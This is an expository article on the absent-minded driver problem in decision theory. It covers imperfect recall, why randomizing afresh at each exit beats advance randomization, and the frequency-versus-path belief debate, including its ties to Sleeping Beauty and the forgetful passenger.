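# Randomized strategies under imperfect recall and the absent-minded driver problem

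## The driver's problem and the terms needed to state it

The absent-minded driver problem is a puzzle in decision theory about an agent who may face the same choice more than once and cannot tell whether he has faced it before. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* as one of several examples of what goes wrong when game theorists drop the usual assumption that players remember everything. It became the example people argued about, and is still the standard case for asking how a forgetful agent should plan and whether he should stick to the plan.

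### The drive home

A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his trip home. To get home, he has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit, for a payoff of 4. If he leaves at the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, for a payoff of 1. The payoffs measure how much he values each outcome, on a scale where he prefers whichever gamble has the higher average payoff.

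The two exits look the same to the driver, and he cannot remember how many he has passed. He knows this while he is still in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that anyone who finds it odd to lose count after so few exits should imagine the seventeenth exit instead.

Drawn as a tree, the problem has two decision points and three endings. The tree starts at the first exit, where Exit ends the trip with a payoff of 0 and Continue leads to the second exit. There, Exit ends the trip at home with a payoff of 4, and Continue ends it at the motel with a payoff of 1. The tree has no chance moves, so the driver's actions at the exits determine the outcome.

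The problem depends on three assumptions. The driver may not use outside help to keep count, such as a mark on the dashboard. He forgets exits but remembers his plan, because the standard model cannot express a limited memory of one's own strategy, as Rubinstein (1998) points out in *Modeling Limited Memory*. He is also equally unsure at both exits which one he has reached. People often forget less evenly, so that a driver would know at the first exit that he had passed none and become unsure only at the second. Piccione and Rubinstein mention this kind of forgetting but set it aside because it needs a different formal framework.

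### Information sets and the test for recall

An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart, so his plan must use the same rule at all of them. Every point in the group must offer the same actions, since otherwise he could use the available actions to tell the points apart. The driver has one information set, which contains both exits. The set describes only what he can perceive, so he may still reason about which exit he is probably at.

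A player can have an information set with several points without having forgotten anything. Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe a penalty kick in which the shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets which side it was, and has to pick again just before kicking. The shot succeeds only if the two picks match. The shooter has an information set with several points because he has forgotten his first pick. The goalkeeper also has one, but only because he jumps without having seen either pick.

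Piccione and Rubinstein distinguish perfect from imperfect recall using the agent's "experience" at each decision point, which is the sequence of information sets he has been in and the actions he took there, ending with his current information set. A problem has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same experience. Otherwise it has imperfect recall, meaning that the agent once had information that would have told two such points apart and no longer has it.

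At the first exit, the driver's record contains only his information set, *d*. At the second, it is *d*, Continue, *d*. The problem has imperfect recall because these records differ even though both exits are in the same information set. The first exit also lies on the way to the second, so one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. Piccione and Rubinstein call this more unusual feature absentmindedness. Tewolde and colleagues measure its degree by the largest number of times a single course of events can pass through one information set, which is two in the driver's problem.

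Most forgetting is of a different kind, as two examples in Rubinstein's chapter show. In one, a man chooses a password, L or R, and later has to repeat it. He earns 1 if he enters L both times, 2 if he enters R both times, and 0 if the entries differ. When he has to repeat the password, he remembers choosing one but not which, so his two possible records differ in the action he took.

In the other example, somebody tells a man which of two actions, left or right, will be the good one at a later date. He can stop at once for a payoff of 2, or go on to the later choice, where his payoff may be higher or lower. By then he has forgotten what he heard, so his possible records differ in an observation rather than an action. The best plan partly makes up for the forgetting. He stops if he hears "left", goes on if he hears "right", and chooses right at the later date, for an expected payoff of 3.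 If he follows this plan, he can infer from reaching the later choice that the message was "right".

In both examples the man goes through each information set at most once, and he knows how far along he is. He has forgotten what happened at an earlier step but remembers that there was one. The driver at the second exit, by contrast, has forgotten that he already made a decision. The number of times he faces the choice also depends on what he chooses, since he sees one exit if he always exits and two if he always continues. Much of the difficulty in later arguments about what he should believe, and about what his choice at an exit controls, comes from this.

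### Pure, mixed and behavioral strategies

A strategy is a complete plan made before the start, and game theorists distinguish three kinds according to whether and when the agent randomizes.

A pure strategy fixes one action for each information set. The driver has only one information set, so he has two pure strategies, neither of which takes him home. He can always exit, for a payoff of 0, or always continue, for a payoff of 1.

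A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies, with a single draw made before the agent starts. The driver can toss a coin in the bar and, depending on the result, either exit at every intersection or continue at every intersection, so he still never gets home.

A behavioral strategy assigns a lottery over actions to each information set, and the agent draws from it independently at every visit. The driver can therefore randomize separately at each exit, which gives him some chance of continuing at the first and leaving at the second. Since the same lottery applies at both exits, the continuation probability *p* fully describes the strategy. The best value of *p*, as judged from the bar, is 2/3.

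Rubinstein notes that an agent can randomize with a rule that depends on some outside random event instead of a literal coin or die. He also points out that a mixed strategy assumes the agent remembers the result of the draw. If the man with the password tosses a coin beforehand to choose between "L both times" and "R both times", his two entries will always match, but only because he still remembers the result at the second entry. If he tosses separately each time, his entries will sometimes differ. An agent who uses a mixed strategy therefore has a little more memory than his information sets suggest, which is why Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies out of their study of forgetful players.

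The terminology took time to become standard. Hillas and Kvasov note in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall* that the mathematician John Isbell, in 1957, used "mixed strategy" for a lottery over behavioral strategies, which they call a "general strategy". Piccione and Rubinstein, and most of the later literature, use the definitions given above.

### One forgetful person, or many agents with one set of instructions

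Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the driver's problem does not strictly require memory loss in the ordinary sense, though the story is most naturally read as one about a person with a poor memory. A driver may fail to realize that he is at the seventeenth exit because he does not recall passing the sixteenth. He may also picture every exit perfectly and still be unable to work out from the pictures which one he is at now. The same decision tree represents both cases.

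Isbell instead interpreted the decision maker as an organization of many agents who want the same thing and act at different times. The strategy is the set of instructions the organization gives them. The organization "forgets" even though no agent has a defective memory, either because the instructions must be simple, so that agents in successive situations receive the same ones, or because the agents cannot communicate. In this version of the driver's problem, a firm stations one agent at each exit, gives both the same instructions, and has no way to tell either agent which exit is his.

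This way of thinking is older than Isbell. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, traces it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose founding 1944 book on game theory treated a bridge partnership as one player. North and South share an interest but see different cards, so the single player "North-South" forgets South's hand whenever it is North's turn. Battigalli also quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who held in 1975 that a game between absolutely rational individuals must have perfect recall, and who made an exception only for teams. On that view, imperfect recall in a single person is a defect of rationality, and a theory of rational choice need not cover it. Neither view quite covers a decision maker that someone builds to forget. Tewolde and colleagues cite the example of an automated driving assistant that must judge the human driver's skill but,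 for privacy reasons, may not store information about that person.

The choice of reading matters once somebody wants to depart from the plan, even though the tree and the payoffs stay the same. Battigalli considers a version of the forgotten message problem in which one member of a team hears the message and another makes the later choice. If the first hears "left" and goes on anyway, against the plan, the second, who knows only the plan, will conclude that the message was "right" and choose accordingly. So the first member has no reason to depart from the plan, and Battigalli thinks that much the same holds for a single person who cannot later observe her own deviation. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accepted that his analysis suits a team with communication difficulties, but they doubted that it suits every such team.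 An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire. Similarly, a person who cannot memorize a long report can sometimes remember its conclusion. The tree does not specify whether the agent can do this. Their objection seems right, and it means that "the agent has imperfect recall" does not fully describe what the agent can do.

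### Where the problem came from

The distinction between perfect and imperfect recall comes from Harold Kuhn, whose 1953 paper on extensive games (games set out as trees) gave the field its standard model. Kuhn allowed players to forget, but he required that no single course of play pass through the same information set twice, which rules out the driver's problem. Isbell dropped this requirement in *Finitary Games* (1957), calling games that met the requirement "linear" and the wider class "nonlinear". Few others studied such games. Steve Alpern did in 1988, calling them games with repeated decisions, but by then most theorists took perfect recall for granted, and Piccione and Rubinstein found only a handful of papers on imperfect recall.

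Piccione and Rubinstein's paper was circulating by 1995 and drew replies before it was in print. *Games and Economic Behavior* published it in 1997 at the head of a symposium, with responses by Itzhak Gilboa, Battigalli, Barton Lipman, Joseph Halpern (one paper alone and one with Adam Grove), and Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry (two papers together). The tone was sometimes sharp. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1996) called the original analysis "unsound" in an early abstract of *The Absent-Minded Driver*, then changed the word to "questionable" in their revision of December 1996. In *More Absentmindedness*, Lipman (1997) remarked that the example seemed to have "touched a nerve", and marveled that a game with one player and one information set could bring out so many ideas from so many eminent people. Piccione and Rubinstein said that the driver had never been the center of their paper,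 though they had expected the example to get most of the attention.

Piccione and Rubinstein claimed that the plan that is best in the bar can stop looking best once the driver reaches an exit, even though he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed. Aumann and colleagues answered that the conflict disappears once we accept that a driver at an exit decides only what to do there. Piccione and Rubinstein considered this a reasonable way to understand the problem but saw no compelling reason to make it the only one. In their closing reply, they sorted the responses by whether the driver has a planning stage before he sets out and whether, at an exit, he can control what he will do at later exits.

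## Why a fresh coin toss at each exit beats any strategy drawn in advance

Suppose the driver decides in the bar to continue with probability *p* at every exit he comes to. He then leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − *p*, for a payoff of 0. To get home he has to continue once and then exit. Since he draws separately at each exit, the two probabilities multiply, and he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*). He continues twice and ends up at the motel with probability *p*². Home is worth 4 and the motel 1, so his expected payoff is

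U(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The expected payoff is 0 at *p* = 0 and 1 at *p* = 1, the two pure strategies. Every *p* strictly between 1/3 and 1 does better than always continuing. Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives 1.25, as Piccione and Rubinstein note. The slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3.

| Strategy | Chance of first exit (0) | Chance of home (4) | Chance of motel (1) | Expected payoff |
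|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One fair toss in the bar | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fair toss at each exit | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Continue with *p* = 2/3 at each exit | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

The fair coin gives him the best possible chance of getting home. The optimal plan slightly lowers that chance to reduce the risk of the disastrous area. Both have an expected payoff far below the 4 he would get if he could remember whether he had already passed an exit.

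### Why the draws must be separate

If the driver tosses a coin once in the bar, continuing at both exits with probability *q* and otherwise leaving at the first, his expected payoff is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*, which is at most 1. In any decision problem, a mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the pure strategies' expected payoffs, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. For the same reason, the driver gains nothing by drawing in the bar among several values of *p*. His expected payoff would be an average of the expected payoffs for those values, each of which is at most 4/3.

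The two fair-coin rows in the table differ only in what happens after the driver passes the first exit. In both cases he leaves at the first exit half the time. If he tossed the coin in the bar, passing the first exit means it came up "continue", so he will pass the second exit too. If he tosses afresh at each exit, he still has an even chance of leaving at the second. To get home, he must continue at the first exit and leave at the second. A single toss in advance fixes the same action for both exits, while fresh tosses let him act differently at each even though he follows the same instruction.

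*Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, makes the same point with a player who sends two proxies into a game with identical strategies. Neither proxy knows whether the other has already arrived. One outcome is worth 100 to the player, but it requires the proxies to act differently. They never do under a mixed strategy, so the player cannot get the 100. A behavioral strategy makes that outcome possible because each proxy randomizes for himself.

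Independent draws are not the best arrangement one could imagine. Suppose a device always gave opposite results at the two exits, with an even chance of either order. The driver would leave at the first exit half the time and get home the other half, for an expected payoff of 2. But something would have to carry the first result forward to the second exit, and that is a kind of memory. Independence is what remains when nothing carries over. (Copies of one AI model may likewise share a random draw or each make their own, and a later section takes up the difference.)

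### Kuhn's theorem and the step that fails

Game theorists can usually ignore the distinction between mixed and behavioral strategies because of a theorem from Kuhn's 1953 paper. Two strategies are equivalent if they give every point in the game tree the same probability of being reached, whatever the other players do. As Foo and Schipper restate the theorem in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025), every mixed strategy of a player with perfect recall has an equivalent behavioral strategy. They also give the converse, that a game has perfect recall if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioral strategy.

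To see where the driver's problem departs from this, it helps to look at how one converts each kind of strategy into the other.

A player with a behavioral strategy can make all his draws before the game, one for each information set, and list the results. At each information set, he then follows its entry on the list. Each possible list is a pure strategy, so drawing the list at random gives him a mixed strategy. If no play of the game passes through the same information set twice, he uses each entry at most once, so it doesn't matter when he made the draw, and the mixed strategy gives the same probabilities as the behavioral strategy.

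This step fails for the absentminded driver because his list has only one entry, which he reads at both exits. If he draws "continue" in advance with probability 2/3, he ends up at the motel with probability 2/3 and never gets home, whereas a fresh toss at each exit with the same odds takes him to the motel with probability 4/9 and home with probability 2/9.

Converting a mixed strategy into a behavioral one is harder. At each information set, the player has to work out how likely his mixed strategy is to select each action, given that he has reached that set. With perfect recall, these probabilities are the same at every point in the set, because he remembers the same moves of his own at each. With imperfect recall, they may depend on a move he no longer remembers. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives a one-player example with four endings,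 in which a mixed strategy reaches the first and last with probability 1/2 each. To match this, the player's second choice would have to depend on his forgotten first choice. If he randomizes separately at each choice, giving both actions positive probability each time, he will sometimes reach the two middle endings as well.

In the driver's problem, no mixed strategy reproduces the behavioral strategy *p* = 2/3, and no behavioral strategy reproduces a single coin toss in the bar. A driver who randomizes at each exit will sometimes get home, while one who tosses only in the bar never will.

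### When randomizing can help a single decision maker

A decision maker may not care that two strategies give different probabilities if some pure strategy has just as high an expected payoff. Isbell established in 1957 when this is true, and Piccione and Rubinstein state and prove the result as their first proposition. Without absentmindedness, for every behavioral strategy there is a pure strategy with at least as high an expected payoff. With absentmindedness, one can assign payoffs to the endings so that some behavioral strategy has a strictly higher expected payoff than any pure strategy.

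The forgotten password, worth 1 for two Ls, 2 for two Rs and 0 for a mismatch, shows how the first half works. Let *a* be the probability that the man enters L the first time and *b* the probability that he enters L the second time. His expected payoff is

*ab* + 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

He makes each choice only once, so the payoff has no squared term in *a* or *b*. With *b* held fixed, the payoff is a straight line in *a*, so it is highest at one of the line's ends (or level throughout). Suppose he begins with *a* = *b* = 1/2, which pays 0.75. With *b* = 1/2, entering R first pays 1 on average and entering L first pays 1/2, so he switches to R for certain and his payoff rises to 1. He then does best to enter R the second time as well, which pays 2. This removes the randomization one choice at a time without ever lowering his payoff.

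The general proof works the same way. Without absentmindedness, the payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one information set, as long as the rest of the strategy stays fixed. The decision maker can therefore put all the weight there on the action with the highest coefficient without lowering the payoff. Repeating this at each information set produces a pure strategy at least as good as the original strategy. It need not be the best pure strategy. If the man had started with *b* = 0.9, he would have ended up entering L twice, for a payoff of 1. But if the decision maker starts from the best behavioral strategy, the resulting pure strategy is equally good.

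The driver uses the same probability *p* at both exits, so raising it changes his behavior at both, and his expected payoff includes a *p*² term. The payoff is therefore a curve in *p*, and it can peak where *p* is strictly between 0 and 1.

For the second half of the proposition, suppose one course of events passes through the same information set twice. Since the decision maker has at least two actions there, some ending requires him to take one action on one visit and a different action on another. If that ending has a payoff of 1 and all others have a payoff of 0, every pure strategy yields 0, because it takes the same action on both visits and never reaches that ending. A behavioral strategy that gives every action some chance will sometimes reach it. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) uses what is probably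 the smallest example, in which a player passes twice through a single information set with two actions and wins 1 only if he takes them in one particular order. If he takes the first action with probability *x*, he wins with probability *x*(1 − *x*), which is at most 1/4, whereas every pure strategy yields 0.

Absentmindedness can make randomization helpful, but whether it does depends on the payoffs. If the motel were worth *m* instead of 1, a driver who continues at each exit with probability *p* would have an expected payoff of 4*p* − (4 − *m*)*p*². For *m* below 2, this is highest at *p* = 2/(4 − *m*), which is less than 1, so he should randomize. If the motel is worth 2 or more, at least half as much as home, he should always continue to it.

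### Three exits

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, use a longer version of the drive with three identical exits. Leaving at the third pays 10, passing all three pays 1, and leaving at either of the first two pays nothing. If the driver continues with probability *x*, his expected payoff is

U(*x*) = *x*³ + 10*x*²(1 − *x*) = 10*x*² − 9*x*³.

The highest power of *x* is now three because he may face the same choice three times. The slope, 20*x* − 27*x*², is zero at *x* = 20/27, or about 0.74, where the payoff is 4000/2187, or about 1.83. The best pure strategy is still to continue every time, for a payoff of 1.

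Randomizing now improves on the best pure strategy by 83 percent, compared with 33 percent in the original problem. Most of this gain comes from the larger prize, since the right exit has become harder to hit. Under the optimal plan, the driver wins the 10 only about 14 percent of the time. He passes all three exits about 41 percent of the time and leaves too early about 45 percent of the time.

If the driver only wanted to leave at exit *n*, his best choice would be to continue with probability 1 − 1/*n* at each exit. His chance of success would be 1/4 for the second exit, 4/27 (about 15 percent) for the third, and about 2 percent for the seventeenth. These chances are much lower than if he could count exits, but still better than under a fixed rule, which would never get him there.

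### A game in which the advance draw wins

Forgetting can also make a mixed strategy better than every behavioral one. For example, a player chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses l or r. An opponent who sees neither move guesses the first. The player gets 1 if his two moves match and the opponent guesses wrong, and 0 otherwise. The penalty kick in *Imperfect-Recall Games* has the same structure but somewhat different payoffs.

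With a mixed strategy, the player can toss a fair coin beforehand to choose between "L, then l" and "R, then r". His moves always match, and the opponent guesses wrong half the time, so the player wins with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does. He cannot guarantee more, because an opponent who guesses at random will be right about the first move half the time.

Now suppose he has to draw separately at each move, choosing L with probability *a* and l with probability *b*. He beats a guess of R only by playing L and l, which has probability *ab*, and a guess of L only by playing R and r, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). He can guarantee only the smaller of these two probabilities. Their product is *a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*), and neither factor can exceed 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16 and the smaller probability is at most 1/4. He reaches 1/4 by tossing a fair coin each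 time, but then his own moves fail to match half the time.

This does not contradict Isbell's result, even though the player never passes through the same information set twice. Isbell's result concerns a single decision maker facing fixed odds. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) extends it to a player whose opponent's strategy is fixed: without absentmindedness, he always has a pure best reply. If the opponent here guesses at random, for instance, playing L and then l every time wins half the time, and no coin is needed. The player randomizes only because an opponent who could predict his first move would always guess it. (For related reasons, some games with imperfect recall have no equilibrium in behavioral strategies, as a later section explains.)

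The advance draw helps because it links the two moves. Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016), in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, point out that a mixed strategy lets a player make his later action depend on information he is supposed to have forgotten. This works only while he remembers the draw. If he forgets it, the value returns to 1/4.

Neither kind of strategy is better in general. A player does better in the matching game if her moves agree, and in the driver's problem if they can differ. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) has an example of each. In the first game, which can last many rounds, a player who draws her whole sequence in advance so that her moves agree within each pair has an even chance of winning each round, and so eventually wins with probability one. No behavioral strategy can ensure this. In the second game, which is close to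 the driver's problem, the player can stay or leave. Always staying and always leaving both lose, so every mixture of the two also loses, and she needs to randomize afresh at each step.

### Whether the driver has a coin at all

The driver can raise his expected payoff from 1 to 4/3 only if he has something to randomize with. In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein first analyzed the problem without a random device, then allowed one. Aumann, Hart and Perry assumed that Piccione and Rubinstein would agree that the version without randomization was not especially interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein disagreed, arguing that rationality concerns how someone chooses from a given set of alternatives and does not require that set to include a coin. They thought the availability of random elements was "not at all obvious".

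It seems right that a model of the absent-minded driver should specify whether he has a random device, because having one changes both his best plan and his best attainable payoff. This requirement is easy to miss because, by Isbell's result, a random device never raises the best attainable payoff for a single decision maker without absentmindedness, so a modeler can leave open whether that decision maker has one.

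The driver also needs a device that can give different answers at the two exits without revealing which one he has reached. If he decides by whether the date is even, he gets the same answer at both exits and does no better than if he had tossed once in the bar. The seconds on his watch would work better if the time between exits varies enough, but he mustn't also use the watch to work out how long he has been driving, because that could reveal which exit he is at. If he has no suitable device, his best plan is to continue at both exits and spend the night at the motel. Piccione and Rubinstein think the conflict between his plan and his reasoning at the exit is at full strength in this case.

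## How likely the driver should think it is that he is at the first exit

The driver would rather continue at the first exit and leave at the second, so what he should do on reaching an exit seems to depend on which one he thinks it is. The usual way to revise a belief is conditioning. One assigns probabilities to all the ways things might go, removes the possibilities that the new information excludes, and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1.

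Coming to an exit doesn't let the driver rule anything out, because every trip includes the first exit and he already knew in the bar that he would see one. "I am at the first exit" and "I am at the second exit" also don't describe mutually exclusive trips, since any trip that reaches the second exit has passed the first. Judged from the bar, he reaches the first exit with probability 1 and the second with probability *p*, and these add up to more than 1 unless he always exits. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that one can still write a formula that looks like Bayes' rule with this sum as the denominator, but they call the similarity "only notational".

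A further difficulty is that the chance of reaching the second exit depends on the driver's own rule. In Leonard Savage's theory, the classic account of decisions under uncertainty, a state of the world is a scenario that does not depend on what the agent does. Being at the second exit is not a state in this sense, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein mention one possible way out of the paradox, which is to give up maximizing expected payoff in such cases. Most writers on the problem have instead asked what the driver should believe given that he follows some particular *p*, and they have given two main answers.

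### Counting visits and counting trips

Suppose the driver makes the trip 900 times, continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit, and the results match the odds exactly. He reaches the first exit 900 times, leaves there 300 times, and continues to the second 600 times. That makes 1,500 visits to an exit, of which 900, or 3/5, are to the first.

Frequency beliefs follow this count. They weight each decision point by how often the agent visits it, so the first exit has weight 1 and the second has weight *p*. The probability that he is at the first exit is then

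1/(1 + *p*).

Piccione and Rubinstein adopted this rule in their original paper. They also showed that it can be derived by conditioning if the possibilities include the time. Suppose it takes one unit of time to drive from one exit to the next, and the driver treats the two moments as equally likely. At the first moment he is at the first exit. At the second moment he is at the second exit with probability *p*, and otherwise has already left the highway. When he sees an exit, he can rule out having left. The remaining possibilities have weights of 1/2 and *p*/2, so the probability that he is at the first exit is again 1/(1 + *p*). But this works only if it makes sense to assign probabilities to what time it is, and the decision tree contains no such probabilities.

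Path beliefs start from whole trips. They keep each complete course of events at its prior weight and divide that weight equally among its visits. In the 900 trips, this amounts to picking a trip at random and then picking one of its visits at random. The 300 trips that end at the first exit have only one visit to pick. The other 600 have two, so in half of those cases the pick is the first exit. Altogether the pick is the first exit in 600 cases out of 900, or 2/3. In general, the probability that he is at the first exit is

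(1 − *p*) + *p*/2 = 1 − *p*/2.

| Continuation probability | First exit, frequency beliefs | First exit, path beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| *p* = 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| *p* = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The rules agree when the driver always continues, since every trip then has two visits, and when he always exits, since he must then be at the first exit. For any *p* in between, path beliefs make the first exit more likely, by at most about nine percentage points. The gap can be larger with more exits. In the three-exit problem, a driver who follows the best plan assigns the first exit a probability of 0.44 under frequency beliefs and 0.54 under path beliefs.

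Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, states both rules for any agent who may not know what time it is. Frequency beliefs are found by giving every point the full probability of the course it lies on, then rescaling. Path beliefs are found by dividing each course's probability among its points. The two rules give the same results whenever all the possible courses have the same number of points in the information set. Without absentmindedness, therefore, both reduce to ordinary conditioning, and there is no need to choose between them.

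Halpern thinks the source of the trouble is not forgetting as such but losing track of time. He also notes that dividing a course's weight equally among its visits takes an extra assumption, that none of them is more likely than another to be the present one. An earlier version of the rule, which he developed with Mark Tuttle, avoided this by assigning no probabilities to the separate visits at all. (Halpern's paper in the 1997 symposium used yet another rule, on which a driver reviewing his plan takes himself to be at the first exit for certain. A later section discusses it.)

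The two rules differ more sharply over how the trip will end. With *p* = 2/3, path beliefs keep the same chances as in the bar: 1/3 for the disastrous area, 2/9 for home and 4/9 for the motel. Frequency beliefs count trips with two visits twice, so the chances become 1/5, 4/15 and 8/15. Under frequency beliefs, then, the driver thinks the disastrous area is less likely once he reaches an exit, even though he always knew he would reach one.

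### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers know this disagreement from the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) took the problem from one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? "Thirders" answer 1/3, because in a long series of such experiments a third of the wakings follow heads. "Halvers" answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake up.

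Thirders have frequency beliefs, giving the three possible wakings equal weight. Halvers have path beliefs, keeping heads at its prior weight of 1/2 and splitting the other half between the two wakings after tails. Schwarz (2008) points out in *The Absentminded Driver* that a driver who tosses a fair coin at each exit is in much the same position as Sleeping Beauty, since the toss at the first exit determines whether he sees one exit or two.

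Elga argues for 1/3 in two steps. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, since she would have no reason to favor either. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could toss the coin afterwards, and a fair coin that has not yet been tossed is equally likely to land either way. So all three wakings are equally likely.

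A halver has to reject the second step, because her view implies that if it is Monday, the chance of heads is 2/3. The driver's version is harder to accept, because he tosses his coin after he arrives at the exit. If he uses a fair coin and has path beliefs, he must think that if this is the first exit, the coin he is about to toss has a 2/3 chance of landing on the side that means he leaves.

Halpern replies that the chance Sleeping Beauty gives heads on the supposition that it is Monday need not equal the chance she would give it on learning that it is Monday. He describes a version of the experiment in which the researchers sometimes tell her the day. If they tell her it is Monday, a halver puts heads at 1/2. If they don't tell her the day, she puts heads at 2/3 on the supposition that it is Monday. These answers are consistent, but it is still odd to put heads at 2/3 when the coin hasn't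 been tossed.

Thirding has odd consequences too. Halpern considers a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time, with one waking after heads and 9,900 after tails. If Beauty is a thirder, she goes to sleep 99 percent sure of heads and wakes up 99 percent sure of tails, although she was going to wake up either way.

### The forgetful passenger

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) defend this kind of change in belief with an example that removes the driving decision. A passenger sits in a car he does not control. At each of two intersections, the car turns off with probability 1/2 and otherwise goes straight. The passenger cannot tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

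At the start, he thinks the car will get past both intersections with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At an intersection, he thinks it is the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. From the first, the car still has a 1/4 chance of getting to the end of the road, and from the second it has a 1/2 chance. Overall, the probability is now

2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

He has learned nothing unexpected, since he was certain from the start that the car would come to an intersection.

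Suppose someone offers him a lottery ticket for $30, once at the start and again at each intersection he reaches. Each ticket pays $100 if the car gets to the end of the road. At the start, a ticket is worth $25 to him, so he would lose $5 on average and refuses. At an intersection, it is worth $33.33, so he expects to gain $3.33 and buys. This looks inconsistent, because at the start he turns down a ticket that he knows he will soon want at the same price.

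Aumann and colleagues answer that a ticket at the start and a ticket "at an intersection" are different purchases. As far as the ticket is concerned, being at the start is just like knowing that he is at the first intersection, where a ticket is a bad buy. At the second intersection a ticket is a good buy, because it is worth $50. He would like to buy only there, but since he cannot tell the intersections apart, he has to buy at both or at neither (or toss a coin each time). If he always buys, there are three ways the trip can go:

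| Outcome | Probability | Tickets bought | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car turns off at the first intersection | 1/2 | 1 | −$30 |
| Car turns off at the second intersection | 1/4 | 2 | −$60 |
| Car gets to the end of the road | 1/4 | 2 | +$140 |

Buying a ticket at every intersection gains him $5 on average. He loses $5 on the ticket he buys at the first intersection and gains $20 on the one he buys at the second, which he reaches half the time. So if he thinks it through before setting out, he will refuse the ticket at the start and plan to buy at every intersection, and he will still want to when he gets to one.

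The calculation also supports frequency beliefs, at least for bets of this kind. The passenger buys one and a half tickets on average, so a total gain of $5 comes to $3.33 per ticket, which is what he expects from each when he buys it. Aumann and colleagues make the same point with a price of $33.33, at which always buying would break even. He will also consider that price fair at an intersection only if he thinks he is at the first one with probability 2/3. A passenger with path beliefs would still put the chance of reaching the end at 1/4. If he judged each ticket separately, he would refuse them all and give up the $5.

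Such a change can also occur without absentmindedness. Aumann and colleagues give a second example, with ordinary forgetting, in which a passenger gives an outcome probability 1/3 at the start and is certain to give it 1/2 later. Frequency and path beliefs coincide in cases without absentmindedness, so a halver has to accept that change too. This weakens the simplest argument for halving, that beliefs should not change when nothing unexpected happens. Halpern's more limited defense is a proof that path beliefs obey a version of that principle when the agent has lost track of time but remembers the sequence of states she has been in. Frequency beliefs can violate it even then.

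### What the journey is worth at an exit

Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, asked what the journey is worth to a driver who has already set out. He follows the best plan, *p* = 2/3, and has no thought of changing it. In the bar, he values the journey at 4/3. If he is at the first exit, the whole problem still lies ahead, so it is still worth 4/3. At the second exit he gets home with probability 1/3 and ends up at the motel with probability 2/3, so it is worth 2. With frequency beliefs, he therefore values it at

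3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 1.6.

As Piccione and Rubinstein report the puzzle, the driver in the bar would consider a payment of 4/3 fair for giving up the journey, but at an exit he would refuse it. He was certain to reach an exit, so it is hard to see why reaching one should make the journey more valuable.

The extra value comes from counting some trips twice, not from any improvement in the trips. Over the 900 trips, the driver gets home 200 times and ends up at the motel 400 times, for a total payoff of 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. The 1.6 is an average over the 1,500 visits, where each visit is assigned the payoff of its trip. Trips that end at home or at the motel count twice in that average, while trips that end in the disastrous area count once.

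With path beliefs, the difference disappears. The three endings keep their prior chances, so the journey is still worth 4/3 when he reaches an exit. This holds however he divides a trip's weight between its visits. But it isn't enough to put the path-belief probability of 2/3 for the first exit into the calculation above, which would give 14/9, or about 1.56. Schwarz shows that a halver must also change the chance of continuing, given that this is the first exit, from *p* to *p*/(2 − *p*). For *p* = 2/3, that lowers it to 1/2. The journey is then worth only 1 if he is at the first exit and 2 if he is at the second, and the average is

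2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3.

So the halver keeps his valuation steady only if he believes that a coin he hasn't tossed yet will not follow its known odds, which is the belief Elga uses to argue against halving.

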